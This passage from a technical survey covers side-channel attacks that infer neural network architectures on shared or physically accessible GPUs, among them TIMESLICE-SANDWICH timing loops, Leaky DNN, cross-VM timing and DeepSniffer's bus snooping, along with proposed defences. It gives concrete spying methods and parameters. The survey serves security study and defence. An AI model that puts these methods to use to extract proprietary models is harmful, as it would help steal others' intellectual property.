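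They tested both with the 50 most popular websites and retrained their classifier on the degraded readings each time, which makes the test fairer because a real attacker would also adapt to the defence. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Measure | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|
| Strict limit on calls | about 40% |
| Rounding to 8 MB | about 7% |
| Rounding to 4 MB and a limit on calls | about 4% |

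A strict limit on calls was not enough, because the spy still saw how much memory the browser held at a few moments, and pages differ enough in total size for this to identify many of them. Rounding to steps of 8 MB worked better because each step is 64 times as large as most of the browser's memory requests, which were 128 KB.

Rate limits worked better against a covert channel that signalled by reserving memory than against website identification, because the channel needs a new reading for every bit, while an attacker can identify a website from a handful of readings. Limiting calls to two per second cut the channel's rate from about 4,000 bits per second to 2.

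The researchers believed that similar limits would work for performance counters, but they did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Rounding can completely hide a small change in free memory, but a counter keeps adding up events. If a spy runs a longer kernel, the count grows while the rounding error stays the same size, so the relative error shrinks. A neural network in service also repeats the same calculation for every request, so a spy can average many readings. Rounding would have to be very coarse to prevent this, and the counters would then be of little use to a developer who wants to know why one short kernel is slow.

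### The cost of closing the counters

The restriction hinders performance engineers most, because they often can't tell from timings alone whether a kernel is waiting for memory or for arithmetic. On a shared cluster they have to ask an administrator for access, and until R610 the administrator had no NVIDIA setting for granting it only to them.

The restriction can also hinder security work. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses counters to check whether a GPU program is running as its developer intended. It records a trusted run of the program and compares later runs with it. An attacker who makes a kernel execute different instructions, or who corrupts its data, will usually change the counts. Nael Abu-Ghazaleh co-wrote both *ShadowScope* and the 2018 paper.

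A single recording of a whole program makes a poor reference, because scheduling and other programs' activity stretch and shift the readings. ShadowScope therefore divides the run into segments and checks each one separately. It places a tiny marker kernel before and after each real kernel. The marker performs an operation that ordinary kernels rarely use, so a jump in the counter for that operation shows where a segment begins or ends. CUPTI also samples counters such as instructions executed and memory reads, and a statistical test compares each segment's readings with its reference.

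Almusaddar and colleagues tested ShadowScope on a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060 against four types of attack. These included buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. At best, ShadowScope caught every attack with no false alarms. The tests ran under controlled conditions, so they don't show how well the method would work on a busy cloud server.

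NVIDIA's rules make such a monitor awkward to deploy. CUPTI can only profile kernels in its own context (the environment a program sets up for its work on the GPU), so the monitor has to run inside the program it protects. The account running that program therefore needs permission to read counters. MPS normally serves one account at a time, so a spy sharing the GPU through MPS would probably be using the same account and have the same permission.

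The monitor's records are also sensitive. When Almusaddar and colleagues ran AlexNet, an image classifier, their markers split the readings into one segment per layer or kernel. Markers can also give the monitor settings such as the input size to help it choose the right reference. Someone trying to steal the architecture would otherwise have to infer those boundaries and sizes from raw readings.

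Almusaddar and colleagues list leakage through accessible counters as one weakness of their software version. They also propose ShadowScope+, a design that does the checking on the GPU itself, so no software has to read the counters. It slows programs by an average of 4.6% and detects two main classes of attack, but GPU makers would have to build it into their chips.

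## Attacks on a GPU shared in turns (2019 to 2026)

The 2018 spy mostly watched a victim that was running at the same time, which required MPS. Under time slicing, NVIDIA's default, the spy and the victim take turns, so the spy has to rely on changes in the caches and on how long it waits. *Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used performance counters to detect the cache changes. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH (Kim and colleagues, presented in August 2026) measures the wait and uses no counters.

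### How a context switch disturbs the spy

A context switch occurs when the GPU stops one program and resumes another. Kim and colleagues describe how the driver puts each program's work into a separate group and a scheduler on the GPU runs the groups in rotation.

While the spy waits for its next turn, the victim's kernels push the spy's data out of the L2 cache. When the spy resumes, its counters show extra cache misses and DRAM reads, as in the 2018 attack. The size of the increase depends on how much data the victim handled. Wang and Oswald identify this effect as the leak that *Leaky DNN* exploits.

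The spy usually needs several readings to identify a layer, because very different layers can have the same effect on the cache. In VGG16, an image classifier that Wei and colleagues attacked, the first convolution has only 1,728 weights, while the first fully connected layer has about 103 million, or 411 MB at four bytes each. But the convolution also writes 12.8 MB of results for each image, so either layer could displace everything the spy had stored in a cache of a few megabytes.

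### Slowing the victim down

The profiler could not read the counters often enough to sample a short layer several times. According to *Time Will Tell* (2024), a paper on timing leaks from language models, Wei and colleagues worked around this limit by launching additional spy kernels. These took GPU time from the victim, so its layers took longer to finish and the spy could take more readings of each one.

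Suppose a layer needs three 2-millisecond turns and the spy can take a reading every 10 milliseconds. If the spy takes one 2-millisecond turn for each of the victim's, the layer lasts 12 milliseconds and the spy gets about one reading, which may include part of the next layer. If the extra kernels give the spy five turns for each of the victim's, the layer lasts 36 milliseconds and the spy gets three or four readings. The victim's program then runs at a sixth of the speed it would reach alone, which its owner might notice.

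Wei and colleagues attacked networks during training, which takes much longer than processing a single request. Training also runs the same layers in the same order for every batch of examples, so a spy that misses a layer once has many more chances to observe it.

### From readings to layers and dimensions

According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), the attack inferred the architecture from the readings using long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. These process a series one step at a time and carry information forward from earlier steps, so they can use the order of the readings as well as their size.

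Some of the LSTMs labelled each stretch of readings with a layer type, such as convolution, fully connected or pooling (which shrinks an image by merging neighbouring values). Others estimated the hyperparameters, which were the number of neurons for a fully connected layer and the number of filters, their size and their stride for a convolution. Filters are small blocks of weights that the layer slides across an image, and the stride is how far a filter moves at each step.

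*Time Will Tell* reports that the LSTMs also voted on the answers. If five votes were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 84% of the time. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because two layers that produce similar readings in one round of training will also do so in the next.

Finally, Wei and colleagues corrected the sequence using common design rules, for example that a convolution usually comes before a pooling layer. These rules help with conventional networks but could introduce errors into a correct reading of an unusual one.

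The attack targeted VGG16, the older image classifier ZFNet, and a multilayer perceptron, which is a stack of fully connected layers. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the attack reconstructed networks like ZFNet and VGG16 "with high precision" but give no figures, so their account does not show how often it got a layer or a dimension wrong. All three networks are simple chains of layers, so success on them would not show that the attack can find the branches and skip connections of more recent designs.

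The attack also needed the counters. NVIDIA had already restricted access to them in its driver, but that offers little protection if the attacker can choose which driver to install. Kim and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues installed an older, unpatched driver in one virtual machine and used it to spy on training in another that shared the same GPU.

### Timing the victim's turn

TIMESLICE-SANDWICH doesn't need access to performance counters. Kim and colleagues used a spy kernel with a single thread that runs an empty loop. The loop does almost no arithmetic and barely uses memory, so the victim's cache activity hardly affects it. The spy records CUDA events just before the kernel starts and just after it ends. Developers use these events to time their own programs. The events have a resolution of 0.5 microseconds and require no special privileges. If the GPU interrupts the kernel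 to give the victim a turn, the time between the two events includes that turn. The GPU's own clock would be less useful, because on some GPUs it stops advancing for a program while another has its turn.

The attacker first needs to know how long a turn can last, which NVIDIA has not fully disclosed. Kim and colleagues measured this on an RTX 3080 by timing loops of 0.5 to 10 milliseconds while another program repeatedly multiplied matrices, with each multiplication taking about 1.8 milliseconds. The shortest loops took no longer than they did alone. When the loop length reached 2.5 milliseconds, the measured time jumped by about 2 milliseconds, and it jumped again at 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5. When they increased the loop length in finer steps, the first jump came at 2.1 milliseconds. A program can therefore hold this GPU for about 2 milliseconds before another gets its turn. The other two GPUs in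 the study had the same limit.

Kim and colleagues then set the spy's loop to 2.5 milliseconds, slightly more than one turn. The spy runs for about 2.1 milliseconds, waits while the victim takes a turn, and then completes the remaining 0.4. The interruption itself adds about 0.2 milliseconds, which gives:

measured time = 2.5 ms + victim's turn + 0.2 ms

The attacker subtracts 2.7 milliseconds from each reading to find how long the victim held the GPU. Readings of 3.2 and 4.5 milliseconds mean turns of 0.5 and 1.8 milliseconds. Longer loops, which spanned two or three of the victim's turns, gave noisier results.

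These readings are too coarse to track small layers. The matrix multiplication in the first section's example takes about 45 microseconds, so a full turn could contain more than 40 kernels of that length. The GPU splits a kernel that needs more than one turn, so one of the spy's readings may cover either a full turn of that kernel or only the remainder. The attack instead relies on the pattern across hundreds or thousands of readings, which recurs as the victim repeats its training steps.

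### Twenty image models in training

Kim and colleagues tested the attack on 20 image classifiers from PyTorch's standard example for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many of the candidates are closely related. Eight belong to the VGG family and have 11 to 19 layers; four of these are the other four with batch normalisation added. Another eight are versions of ResNet, and the remaining four are versions of ShuffleNet V2 with different numbers of filters.

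The recordings showed some of these differences. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern contained longer runs of readings around 4.5 milliseconds. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-13 produced more readings between 3 and 4 milliseconds, which correspond to turns of 0.3 to 1.3 milliseconds. The ShuffleNet patterns all had similar lengths, but the times within them differed.

For each model, the researchers recorded 100 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images, here 4,000 of them. They trained an LSTM to match each epoch's readings to one of the 20 names. (The paper gives the total as 20,000 recordings, although 100 for each of 20 models would be 2,000.) They then tested it on 50 new epochs per model with the same images and 50 with different ones. The F1 scores were as follows:

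| GPU | Architecture | Same images | Different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | Turing | 94.90% | 94.04% |
| RTX 3080 | Ampere | 93.73% | 93.53% |
| RTX 4090 | Ada Lovelace | 95.75% | 94.43% |

The average accuracy is 94.40%, compared with 5% for random guessing. Changing the images lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points, as expected, since the amount of arithmetic in these networks depends on an image's size and not its content. The drivers dated from 2021 to 2025, well after NVIDIA had restricted the counters, but the restriction did not affect the attack.

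The result is strong evidence that the length of a program's turns can identify a network, even among similar candidates. Kim and colleagues report no test of whether an attacker could prepare on one type of GPU and attack another. They also report no test with a different batch size, which would change how long the victim's kernels run.

### When other programs share the GPU

In the main test, the spy and the victim had the GPU to themselves. On a busy machine the spy's wait may include other programs' turns as well as the victim's. Kim and colleagues simulated this on the RTX 4090 by running one, two or three copies of a program from Rodinia in the background. They varied the number separately for the attacker's training recordings and for the attack itself. This table gives the F1 scores:

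| Jobs during training recordings | 1 job during attack | 2 jobs during attack | 3 jobs during attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| 2 | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| 3 | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

When the number of background jobs was the same in training and in the attack, the average was 85.87%. Three background jobs did not hurt the attack more than one did, so the classifier could handle the extra delays if it had been trained on them. When the number differed, the average fell to 67.67%, and the worst case was 50.16%, for a classifier trained with one job and tested with three.

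Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker can use nvidia-smi to see how many programs are running and how busy the GPU is. An attacker with a classifier for each level of activity could then choose the right one, which would bring the results closer to the 85.87%. However, the background jobs in the experiment were all copies of the same program. Unrelated jobs that start, stop and change behaviour would be harder to prepare for, and it didn't measure how much harder.

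### A name from a list

Kim and colleagues call their experiment "model recovery" and describe an attacker who exfiltrates the victim's trained model, but in this report's terms it is architecture prediction. The classifier would assign one of 20 labels to any network, including one designed from scratch. It does not estimate individual layers or dimensions, and it recovers no weights.

An attacker who learns a network's name can look up every layer in the published design if the company trained a standard network, such as ResNet-50, on its own data. If the company changed the design, the attacker gets at best the name of a similar network, which doesn't reveal the changes. *Leaky DNN* attempted the harder task of rebuilding the layers, but it needed counters that ordinary users can no longer read.

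The attack also depends on the programs taking turns. MPS runs CUDA programs simultaneously, and Kim and colleagues measured no delay from a matrix multiplication when it was on. MPS would therefore hide a network from this spy but expose the network to spies that measure contention. It doesn't protect a browser, because browsers draw pages through graphics interfaces that MPS does not support, so they still take turns with CUDA programs. Kim and colleagues identified which of 200 websites Chrome was displaying with 92.11% accuracy under ordinary time slicing and 93.56% with MPS on.

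### From one virtual machine to another

Virtual machines give each customer a separate operating system and GPU driver, and the customer typically cannot access the performance counters. In 2019, a year before *Leaky DNN*, Liu, Wei and colleagues at the University of Virginia showed in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization* that a spy did not need the counters. They set up two virtual machines on a computer with an Intel HD530, a small GPU built into the processor. Intel's virtualisation software let the machines take turns using the GPU.

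The spy's kernel read a number from a random place in an array, squared it and wrote it back. A program launched this kernel repeatedly and recorded each run time using the timing events of OpenCL, a programming interface similar to CUDA. Meanwhile, the other machine labelled photographs with one of five image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-16 or one of three versions of GoogLeNet.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 series of 1,000 timings for each workload. They used software to calculate more than 1,200 statistics from each series, including the mean and skew, and kept the 400 most useful. They trained several classifiers on 80% of the series and tested them on the rest. A random forest and a nearest-neighbours classifier both identified the network correctly every time. Naive Bayes had an F1 score of 0.90, and AdaBoost had a score of 0.50.

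In a separate test, the spy had to determine whether the other machine was idle, playing a 4K video or running a game. The best classifiers had F1 scores of 0.95, slightly below their results on the neural networks.

A perfect score on five networks is less impressive than Kim and colleagues' 94% on 20. The five networks differ widely in size, and no third machine was using the GPU. The small integrated GPU also exaggerates the effect, since a heavy network takes up much of its capacity. But the experiment shows that separate operating systems and drivers do not prevent the leak, because both machines still wait for the same chip.

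Liu and colleagues attribute the delays to competition for memory and computing units. But they also say Intel's method gives all the computing units to one virtual machine at a time, which allows little direct competition. Much of the delay may therefore have come from waiting for a turn. Kim and colleagues later isolated this effect with a kernel that does almost nothing.

### Defences that keep the GPU shared

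Restricting or blurring the timing events would stop TIMESLICE-SANDWICH in its current form. Kim and colleagues doubt this defense would last, because the scheduler would still give the victim turns of different lengths and an attacker might find another way to time them.

Detecting the spy is also difficult. Existing detectors for side-channel attacks look for unusual numbers of hardware events, such as cache misses, and an empty loop causes hardly any. The loop's regularity is more suspicious, since ordinary programs rarely launch the same kernel of the same length thousands of times. In 2019, Liu and colleagues proposed that the hypervisor watch for such patterns and then change the schedule or move the suspected spy to another machine. A detector would still have to avoid flagging harmless repetitive programs, such as performance tests.

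Changing the schedule would address the cause more directly. The spy's 2.5-millisecond loop works only because it is slightly longer than one turn, so an operator would disrupt it by changing the maximum turn length unpredictably. NVIDIA's software for cars already offers three maximum lengths, depending on a program's priority. Kim and colleagues also suggest giving every program turns of exactly the same length, so the spy always sees the same delay.

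But equal turns would waste capacity. If the victim has 0.5 milliseconds of work and its turn lasts 2 milliseconds, the GPU sits idle for the other 1.5. If the GPU moves on early, the spy can measure the difference again. Liu and colleagues propose a milder version for virtual machines, capping how much of the GPU each one can use. This would make heavy and light networks look more alike without making them identical. Neither team tested its proposals, so it is unclear how much accuracy an attacker would lose or how much other users' work would slow down.

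When Kim and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA acknowledged it but said such leaks are hard to eliminate without significantly reducing performance. For highly sensitive work, the company recommended using its isolation features to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU.

### Dedicated GPUs and hardware partitions

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes this kind of sharing. A spy on another chip does not take turns with the victim, so it cannot measure the wait or the disturbed caches. A dedicated GPU also prevents the 2018 attack, which depended on contention within the chip. It does not protect traffic on the links between GPUs, or help if the spy already runs under the victim's account. The main drawback is cost, because a small network can leave most of a large GPU idle.

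NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available on server GPUs since the Ampere generation, divides one GPU into several instances, each with its own share of the hardware. Programs in different instances run side by side instead of taking turns, so a spy in one instance can't use its own waiting time to measure a victim in another. Kim and colleagues expect MIG to stop their attack as long as the operator never places the spy and the victim in the same instance, where they would still take turns. They did not test this, and all three of their GPUs were consumer cards, which do not offer MIG.

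The instances still share some parts of the chip. Wang and Oswald describe a covert channel between MIG instances through a shared translation lookaside buffer, a small cache of recent translations from a program's memory addresses to physical ones. The sender pushes the receiver's entries out of this cache, and the receiver measures the resulting delay in its next reads.

This result shows that the separation between instances is incomplete, so a customer with a valuable architecture has reason to prefer a whole GPU. It does not show that a spy could identify a neural network in the neighbouring instance, because a covert channel needs a program that deliberately sends data, and a neural network doesn't do that. Consumer cards have no such partitions, so a laboratory that shares them can either assign each card to one user at a time or let users take turns and accept that they may learn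 something about one another's work.

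## Reconstructing layers from memory traffic with DeepSniffer (2020)

Hu and colleagues designed DeepSniffer for an attacker who can buy a product that runs the network, such as a car. A dedicated GPU keeps other customers away from the network but doesn't stop this attacker. DeepSniffer works out the network's layers from how long each kernel runs and how much data it moves, without a set of candidate architectures. On six well-known image classifiers, its error rate for the layer sequence was between 2% and 14%. However, the researchers took the timing and traffic readings from performance counters, as a substitute for probes on the GPU's wiring.

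### What the attacker can observe

Hu and colleagues assume the attacker has physical access to one device and wants to attack every other device that runs the same network. The attacker could hold an antenna near the circuit board and use the board's electromagnetic emissions to estimate how long each kernel runs and how much data it reads from and writes to DRAM.

Alternatively, the attacker could attach probes to two buses, which is called bus snooping. The memory bus, between the GPU and its DRAM, carries the address of every read and write. The PCIe bus, between the CPU and the GPU, carries the messages that launch each kernel and report that it has finished, so the attacker can work out how long the kernel ran. The attacker in this scenario sees addresses but not data, so encrypting the data would not stop the attack.

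The attacker must then work out which kernels belong to which layer. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a typical network has 65 to 1,500 kernels. A single convolution can take more than ten kernels. NVIDIA's cuDNN library has seven algorithms for convolution and chooses between them as the program runs, so two convolutions in one network may produce quite different kernels.

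### Five measurements for each kernel

DeepSniffer describes each kernel by five numbers:

- its run time
- the volume of data it reads from DRAM
- the volume of data it writes to DRAM
- the ratio of its input to its output, where the input is whatever the previous kernel wrote
- its dependency distance, which is how many kernels back the attacker has to go to find the oldest result that it reads.

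Suppose a convolution writes 12.8 MB. The next kernel, a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it also writes 12.8 MB and its ratio is 1. A pooling kernel then halves the image's height and width and writes 3.2 MB, for a ratio of 4. All three kernels have a dependency distance of 1. A kernel that adds a result from five kernels earlier, as in a skip connection, has a distance of 5.

These numbers distinguish pooling from ReLU, but not ReLU from batch normalisation, which also writes as much as it reads. Hu and colleagues found that a classifier given each kernel in isolation mislabelled about 30% of kernels, and more than half in deeper networks.

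### A decoder from speech recognition

Speech recognition has a similar problem, because many sounds are ambiguous without the words around them. The order of layers in a network also follows something like a grammar. Designers usually put batch normalisation or a ReLU after a convolution. They rarely put a fully connected layer directly after a convolution, because both are linear and two linear operations in a row add little.

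DeepSniffer therefore uses a standard method from speech recognition. An LSTM reads the measurements in order and gives each kernel a probability for each of seven layer types: convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, addition and concatenation (joining several results end to end). A decoder based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) then finds the most probable sequence of layers. CTC was designed for recordings with more time steps than words, so it also suits networks that run more kernels than they have layers.

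In an invented example, three kernels have these probabilities:

| Kernel | Convolution | Batch normalisation | ReLU | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A blank means that no new layer starts at that kernel. The decoder merges neighbouring repeats of a label and then drops the blanks. Taking the most likely label for each kernel gives convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU, with a probability of 0.90 × 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.36.

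But three labellings reduce to the sequence convolution, ReLU. Kernels 1 and 2 could both be part of the convolution (0.315), kernel 2 could be blank (0.225), or kernel 1 could be blank (0.035). Their probabilities add up to 0.575, so the decoder outputs this shorter sequence and treats kernel 2 as part of the convolution.

DeepSniffer made far fewer errors when it used the order of the layers. The classifier that used only single kernels had an error rate of 0.18 on simple chains of layers and 0.5 on complex networks, compared with 0.065 and 0.104 for the full method. Like the design rules in *Leaky DNN*, the patterns DeepSniffer learned could lead to errors on unconventional networks, because the researchers built even its random training networks from conventional blocks, such as a convolution followed by a ReLU.

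### Connections from addresses

The sequence of layers doesn't show which layers are connected. DeepSniffer finds connections by looking for layers that read addresses an earlier layer wrote to. When a trained network processes an image, its weights don't change, so the only data the GPU writes and later reads back are the intermediate results that pass between layers.

Consider four layers that use memory areas A to D:

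| Layer | Reads results from | Writes results to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ReLU | an earlier layer | A |
| 2. Convolution | A | B |
| 3. Convolution | B | C |
| 4. Addition | A and C | D |

Layer 2 reads what layer 1 wrote, and layer 3 reads what layer 2 wrote. Layer 4 reads what layers 1 and 3 wrote, so the link from layer 1 to layer 4 is a skip connection. An attacker with only an antenna can't see memory addresses and so can't find this link, which is why Hu and colleagues limit that attacker to networks whose layers form a single chain.

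A probe cannot see reads served from a cache. But the GPU finishes one branch of a network before it starts the next, so an early result has often left the cache by the time another branch needs it. In the researchers' measurements, addition layers missed the cache on more than 98% of reads and concatenation layers on more than half. DeepSniffer needs only one matching address to link two layers. If it finds no reader for a layer's output, it connects that layer to the next one in the sequence.

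Memory reuse could create false links between layers. Suppose layer 4 writes its result to B instead of D, because the network no longer needs what B held. The published rule compares each layer's reads with the writes of every earlier layer, so it would link a fifth layer that reads B to both layer 2 and layer 4. Counting only the latest write to each address would avoid the false link to layer 2.

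### Dimensions from ReLU traffic

ReLU kernels also miss the cache on more than 98% of reads, so the volume they read from DRAM is almost exactly the size of their input. That input is the previous layer's output, and the ReLU's own output has the same size and goes to the next layer. Hu and colleagues spread these sizes through the network and then looked for dimensions that fit them. For a convolution, the output height is:

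output height = ⌊(input height + 2 × padding − filter size) / stride⌋ + 1

Padding is the number of rows of zeros added at each edge, and the brackets mean rounding down. The output height times the output width times the number of filters must equal the output size.

DeepSniffer estimated that the first ReLU in ResNet18 handles 803,008 numbers. The true figure is 802,816, so the estimate was only 0.02% too high. Even the exact figure fits more than one design, however. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, both of these convolutions produce it:

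| | Filter size | Stride | Padding | Output height and width | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 112 | 64 |
| Alternative | 3 | 1 | 1 | 224 | 16 |

Hu and colleagues assumed a stride of 1, which is common but would give the wrong answer here. Filters of size 1 or 5 would also fit with suitable padding. The researchers chose at random among the dimensions that met the constraints, and the four sets they picked for ResNet18 all differed from the original. They needed only an approximate copy to design images that fool the victim.

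Estimated sizes were up to 98% accurate for most layer types but less accurate for fully connected layers, which usually come last and handle so little data that it may stay in the cache. For these layers, the researchers used the volume of data that each layer itself read.

### How accurate the sequences were

The layer error rate is the edit distance between the predicted and true layer sequences, divided by the length of the true sequence. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. For example, the true sequence might be convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, fully connected. If the prediction omits only batch normalisation, one insertion corrects it, so the error rate is 1/5, or 0.2. The rate can exceed 1 if the prediction contains many extra layers.

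Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, trained DeepSniffer on 80% of them and used the rest to check for overfitting. They then tested it on published networks:

| Network | Simulated attacker | Layer error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Antenna | 0.020 |
| VGG19 | Antenna | 0.017 |
| ResNet34 | Bus snooping | 0.040 |
| ResNet101 | Bus snooping | 0.067 |
| ResNet152 | Bus snooping | 0.068 |
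| NASNet-Large | Bus snooping | 0.144 |

ResNet152 has 514 layers if every normalisation, ReLU and addition counts as a layer, so an error rate of 0.068 means about 35 corrections. Some errors matter more than others. In the 2019 version, Hu and colleagues print a full prediction for ResNet34 that has every convolution and addition in the right place, and its only mistakes are two extra ReLUs in a sequence of 124 layers. NASNet-Large, a network designed by automatic search, has many more branches and was the hardest to reconstruct.

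Memory addresses are useful mainly for finding the connections between layers, and they made the predicted layer sequences only slightly more accurate. On random networks with both skip connections and concatenations, the error rate was about 0.12 with the antenna's readings and 0.10 with the bus readings, which include addresses.

### Counters in place of probes

Hu and colleagues ran the networks in PyTorch on a Tesla K40 and used its performance counters to "emulate bus snooping", without attaching a probe or an antenna. The experiment therefore shows that run times and data volumes contain enough information to identify layers, but not that an attacker could capture them from outside. A counter gives a clean total for each kernel, whereas a snooper would have to record a very fast stream of addresses, match it to kernels and deal with gaps in the recording.

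The evidence for the connections between layers is weaker still. Counters record the number of reads and writes but not their addresses, and the researchers give error rates for layer sequences and sizes but not for connections.

DeepSniffer describes bus snooping as practical and cheap, citing work on the Xbox console and a tool that traces the memory of ordinary computers. A modern data-centre GPU is harder to probe because its memory chips sit in the same package as the processor. The PCIe bus is more exposed. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an attack called Hermes that reconstructed networks from recorded PCIe traffic alone. Unlike DeepSniffer's attacker, Hermes used the data in the packets.

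Confidential computing would help on the PCIe bus by encrypting traffic, but it may protect the memory less. Jain and colleagues write that NVIDIA only controls access to the memory and leaves its contents unencrypted, which contradicts Wang and Oswald's account.

The DeepSniffer results are better evidence about an attacker who can read the victim's counters directly, such as an administrator of the machine.

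### Which signals identify a layer

Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, repeated the attack on newer GPUs to measure how much each type of reading contributes. They profiled 6,000 random networks for small images on a GTX 1660 and 6,000 for larger images on an RTX 3090. They then trained five LSTMs of different sizes on each set of readings. The table gives the range of error rates across the five:

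| Readings | Small images | Larger images |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 |
| Run time and DRAM traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 |
| Run time, DRAM traffic and cache counters | 0–0.013 | 0–0.004 |

With every counter available, the predictions were almost perfect. These sequences were easier to predict than DeepSniffer's, because the researchers labelled only the main operations, such as convolutions, and ignored the normalisation and ReLU steps that the compiler had merged into them. DRAM traffic made the biggest difference for larger images. The cache counters almost eliminated the remaining errors, but they measure activity inside the chip, which probes on a bus can't observe.

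Nsight Compute produced these readings by replaying each kernel, so they contain little noise. A signal that works under these conditions may be useless if it varies between runs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for this in *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022). They call any hardware reading that carries information about a network's layers an "arch-hint". A good arch-hint should differ between layers but stay the same when a layer runs again. They measured both kinds of variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and scored each signal by dividing its variation between layers by its variation between runs.

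They tested eight signals by running one image classifier ten times on a Titan RTX with unified memory. In this arrangement the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses, and the GPU fetches a page of data from the CPU's memory when it first needs it. These are five of the results:

| Signal | Variation between layers | Variation between runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache writes | 1.55 | 0.0017 | 873 |
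| Amount of data fetched from the CPU | 3.55 | 0.0081 | 437 |
| Delay from missing pages | 2.24 | 0.095 | 23 |
| Kernel run time | 1.81 | 0.11 | 17 |
| DRAM reads | 1.34 | 0.51 | 2.6 |

The signals' variation between layers differs by less than a factor of three, but their variation between runs differs by a factor of 300, so stability accounts for most of the differences in score. DRAM reads, which DeepSniffer relies on for its sizes, had the lowest score of all eight signals. Unified memory disturbs DRAM reads and run times, so the low score doesn't undermine DeepSniffer's results. Wang and colleagues argue that both are stable when a program first copies its data to the GPU, as most do.

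Unified memory also creates new signals. A convolution or fully connected layer fetches its weights from the CPU, and the amount of data fetched is close to the size of those weights. A layer with 256 input channels and 512 filters of 3 × 3 has 1,179,648 weights, or 4.7 MB at four bytes each. Pooling layers have no weights to fetch, but they cause a delay when they first use the memory for their output. Batch normalisation and ReLU cause neither effect because their data is already on the GPU. These signals should appear mainly on the first run, since the weights can then stay in the GPU's memory.

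A signal with a high score isn't necessarily useful by itself. The amount of data fetched scored 437, but it recovered only about half of the layer sequence because it can't distinguish layers that fetch nothing. Combining the three unified-memory signals with L2 reads and writes raised accuracy to about 95% on eight networks. Wang and colleagues also took their readings from counters instead of probes. They had to modify the software themselves to run the networks in unified memory, so the result is weak evidence of how many real systems are exposed.

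### Adding noise

A defender could disguise memory traffic by adding fake reads and writes. Hu and colleagues simulated this by randomly changing DeepSniffer's measurements. With changes of up to 5%, the average error rate was 0.08, about the same as without noise. At 30%, it rose to 0.16. For a network as long as ResNet34, that increase would mean about 20 corrections instead of 10.

Hu and colleagues say in the 2019 version that they changed only the read and write volumes. The decoder could still rely on accurate run times and the usual order of layers. An attacker who owns the device can also average out noise that is independent in each run. Averaging 100 recordings made with the same input image reduces a 30% error to about 3%. Fake traffic also slows the victim, since a kernel limited by memory bandwidth takes about 30% longer if it moves 30% more data.

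The DeepSniffer paper suggests, without testing it, that fake connections between layers might be a better defense than random noise. A defender would have layers read addresses that unrelated layers had written, which would make DeepSniffer infer connections that don't exist.

### Hiding the addresses

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which data a program is using. *LAORAM* (2021) explains that an ORAM system accesses many blocks of memory for each one the program requests, and keeps reshuffling them so that the next request for the same block goes to different addresses. In Path ORAM, a common design, the blocks form a tree, which is deeper for larger memories, and the system reads a whole path from the root to a leaf. With five levels and two blocks at each node, it reads ten blocks to obtain one.

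Hu and colleagues say ORAM can require up to ten times the memory bandwidth and consider it impractical for GPUs. Newer designs reduce this overhead, but *Palermo* (2024), which proposes special hardware for ORAM, still describes it as significant.

ORAM would also fail to stop much of the leak. According to *TENNOR* (2026), an observer of an ORAM system can't tell which data the program uses but can still count its operations. DeepSniffer's antenna attacker, who can't see addresses either, still had error rates of only about 0.06 to 0.12 on random networks. ORAM would hide the connections between layers, but the defender would also have to make the layers' data volumes and run times look alike.

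*Visor* (2020), a system for private video analysis, protects the input rather than the network's architecture. It makes an image classifier's memory accesses on a GPU independent of the picture. An observer then learns nothing about the picture from the accesses, but the accesses still depend on the shapes of the layers.

CloakLM disguises the memory of language models with less overhead. It scatters a model's weights across the GPU's memory, shuffles the layers and limits the PCIe bandwidth available to an attacker. Jain and colleagues report almost no loss of speed. Their stated aim is to make stolen copies of the memory harder to reassemble, not to guarantee secrecy. Moving the weights doesn't change how many bytes each layer needs, so an attacker who measures data volumes and run times could probably still recognise the layers.

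### Compiling the network differently

Compilers such as TVM convert a network into code for a particular GPU, merging operations and choosing their own tile sizes. Hu and colleagues suggested that these changes might confuse an attacker who had trained on ordinary PyTorch networks.

Li and colleagues found that standard TVM is too predictable for this. They had it optimise the same convolution with 200, 400 and 800 attempts, and it produced the same design every time. An attacker can therefore compile training networks with TVM and learn what its output looks like.

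*Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier attacks fail on networks that contain merged operations. Its attack first learns how TVM merges operations and predicts which ones are present. A second model then predicts the layers from the order of the operations. The attack outperformed earlier methods and also worked on recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. Compiling a network therefore does not protect it from an attacker who knows which compiler the victim used.

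### Obfuscating the architecture

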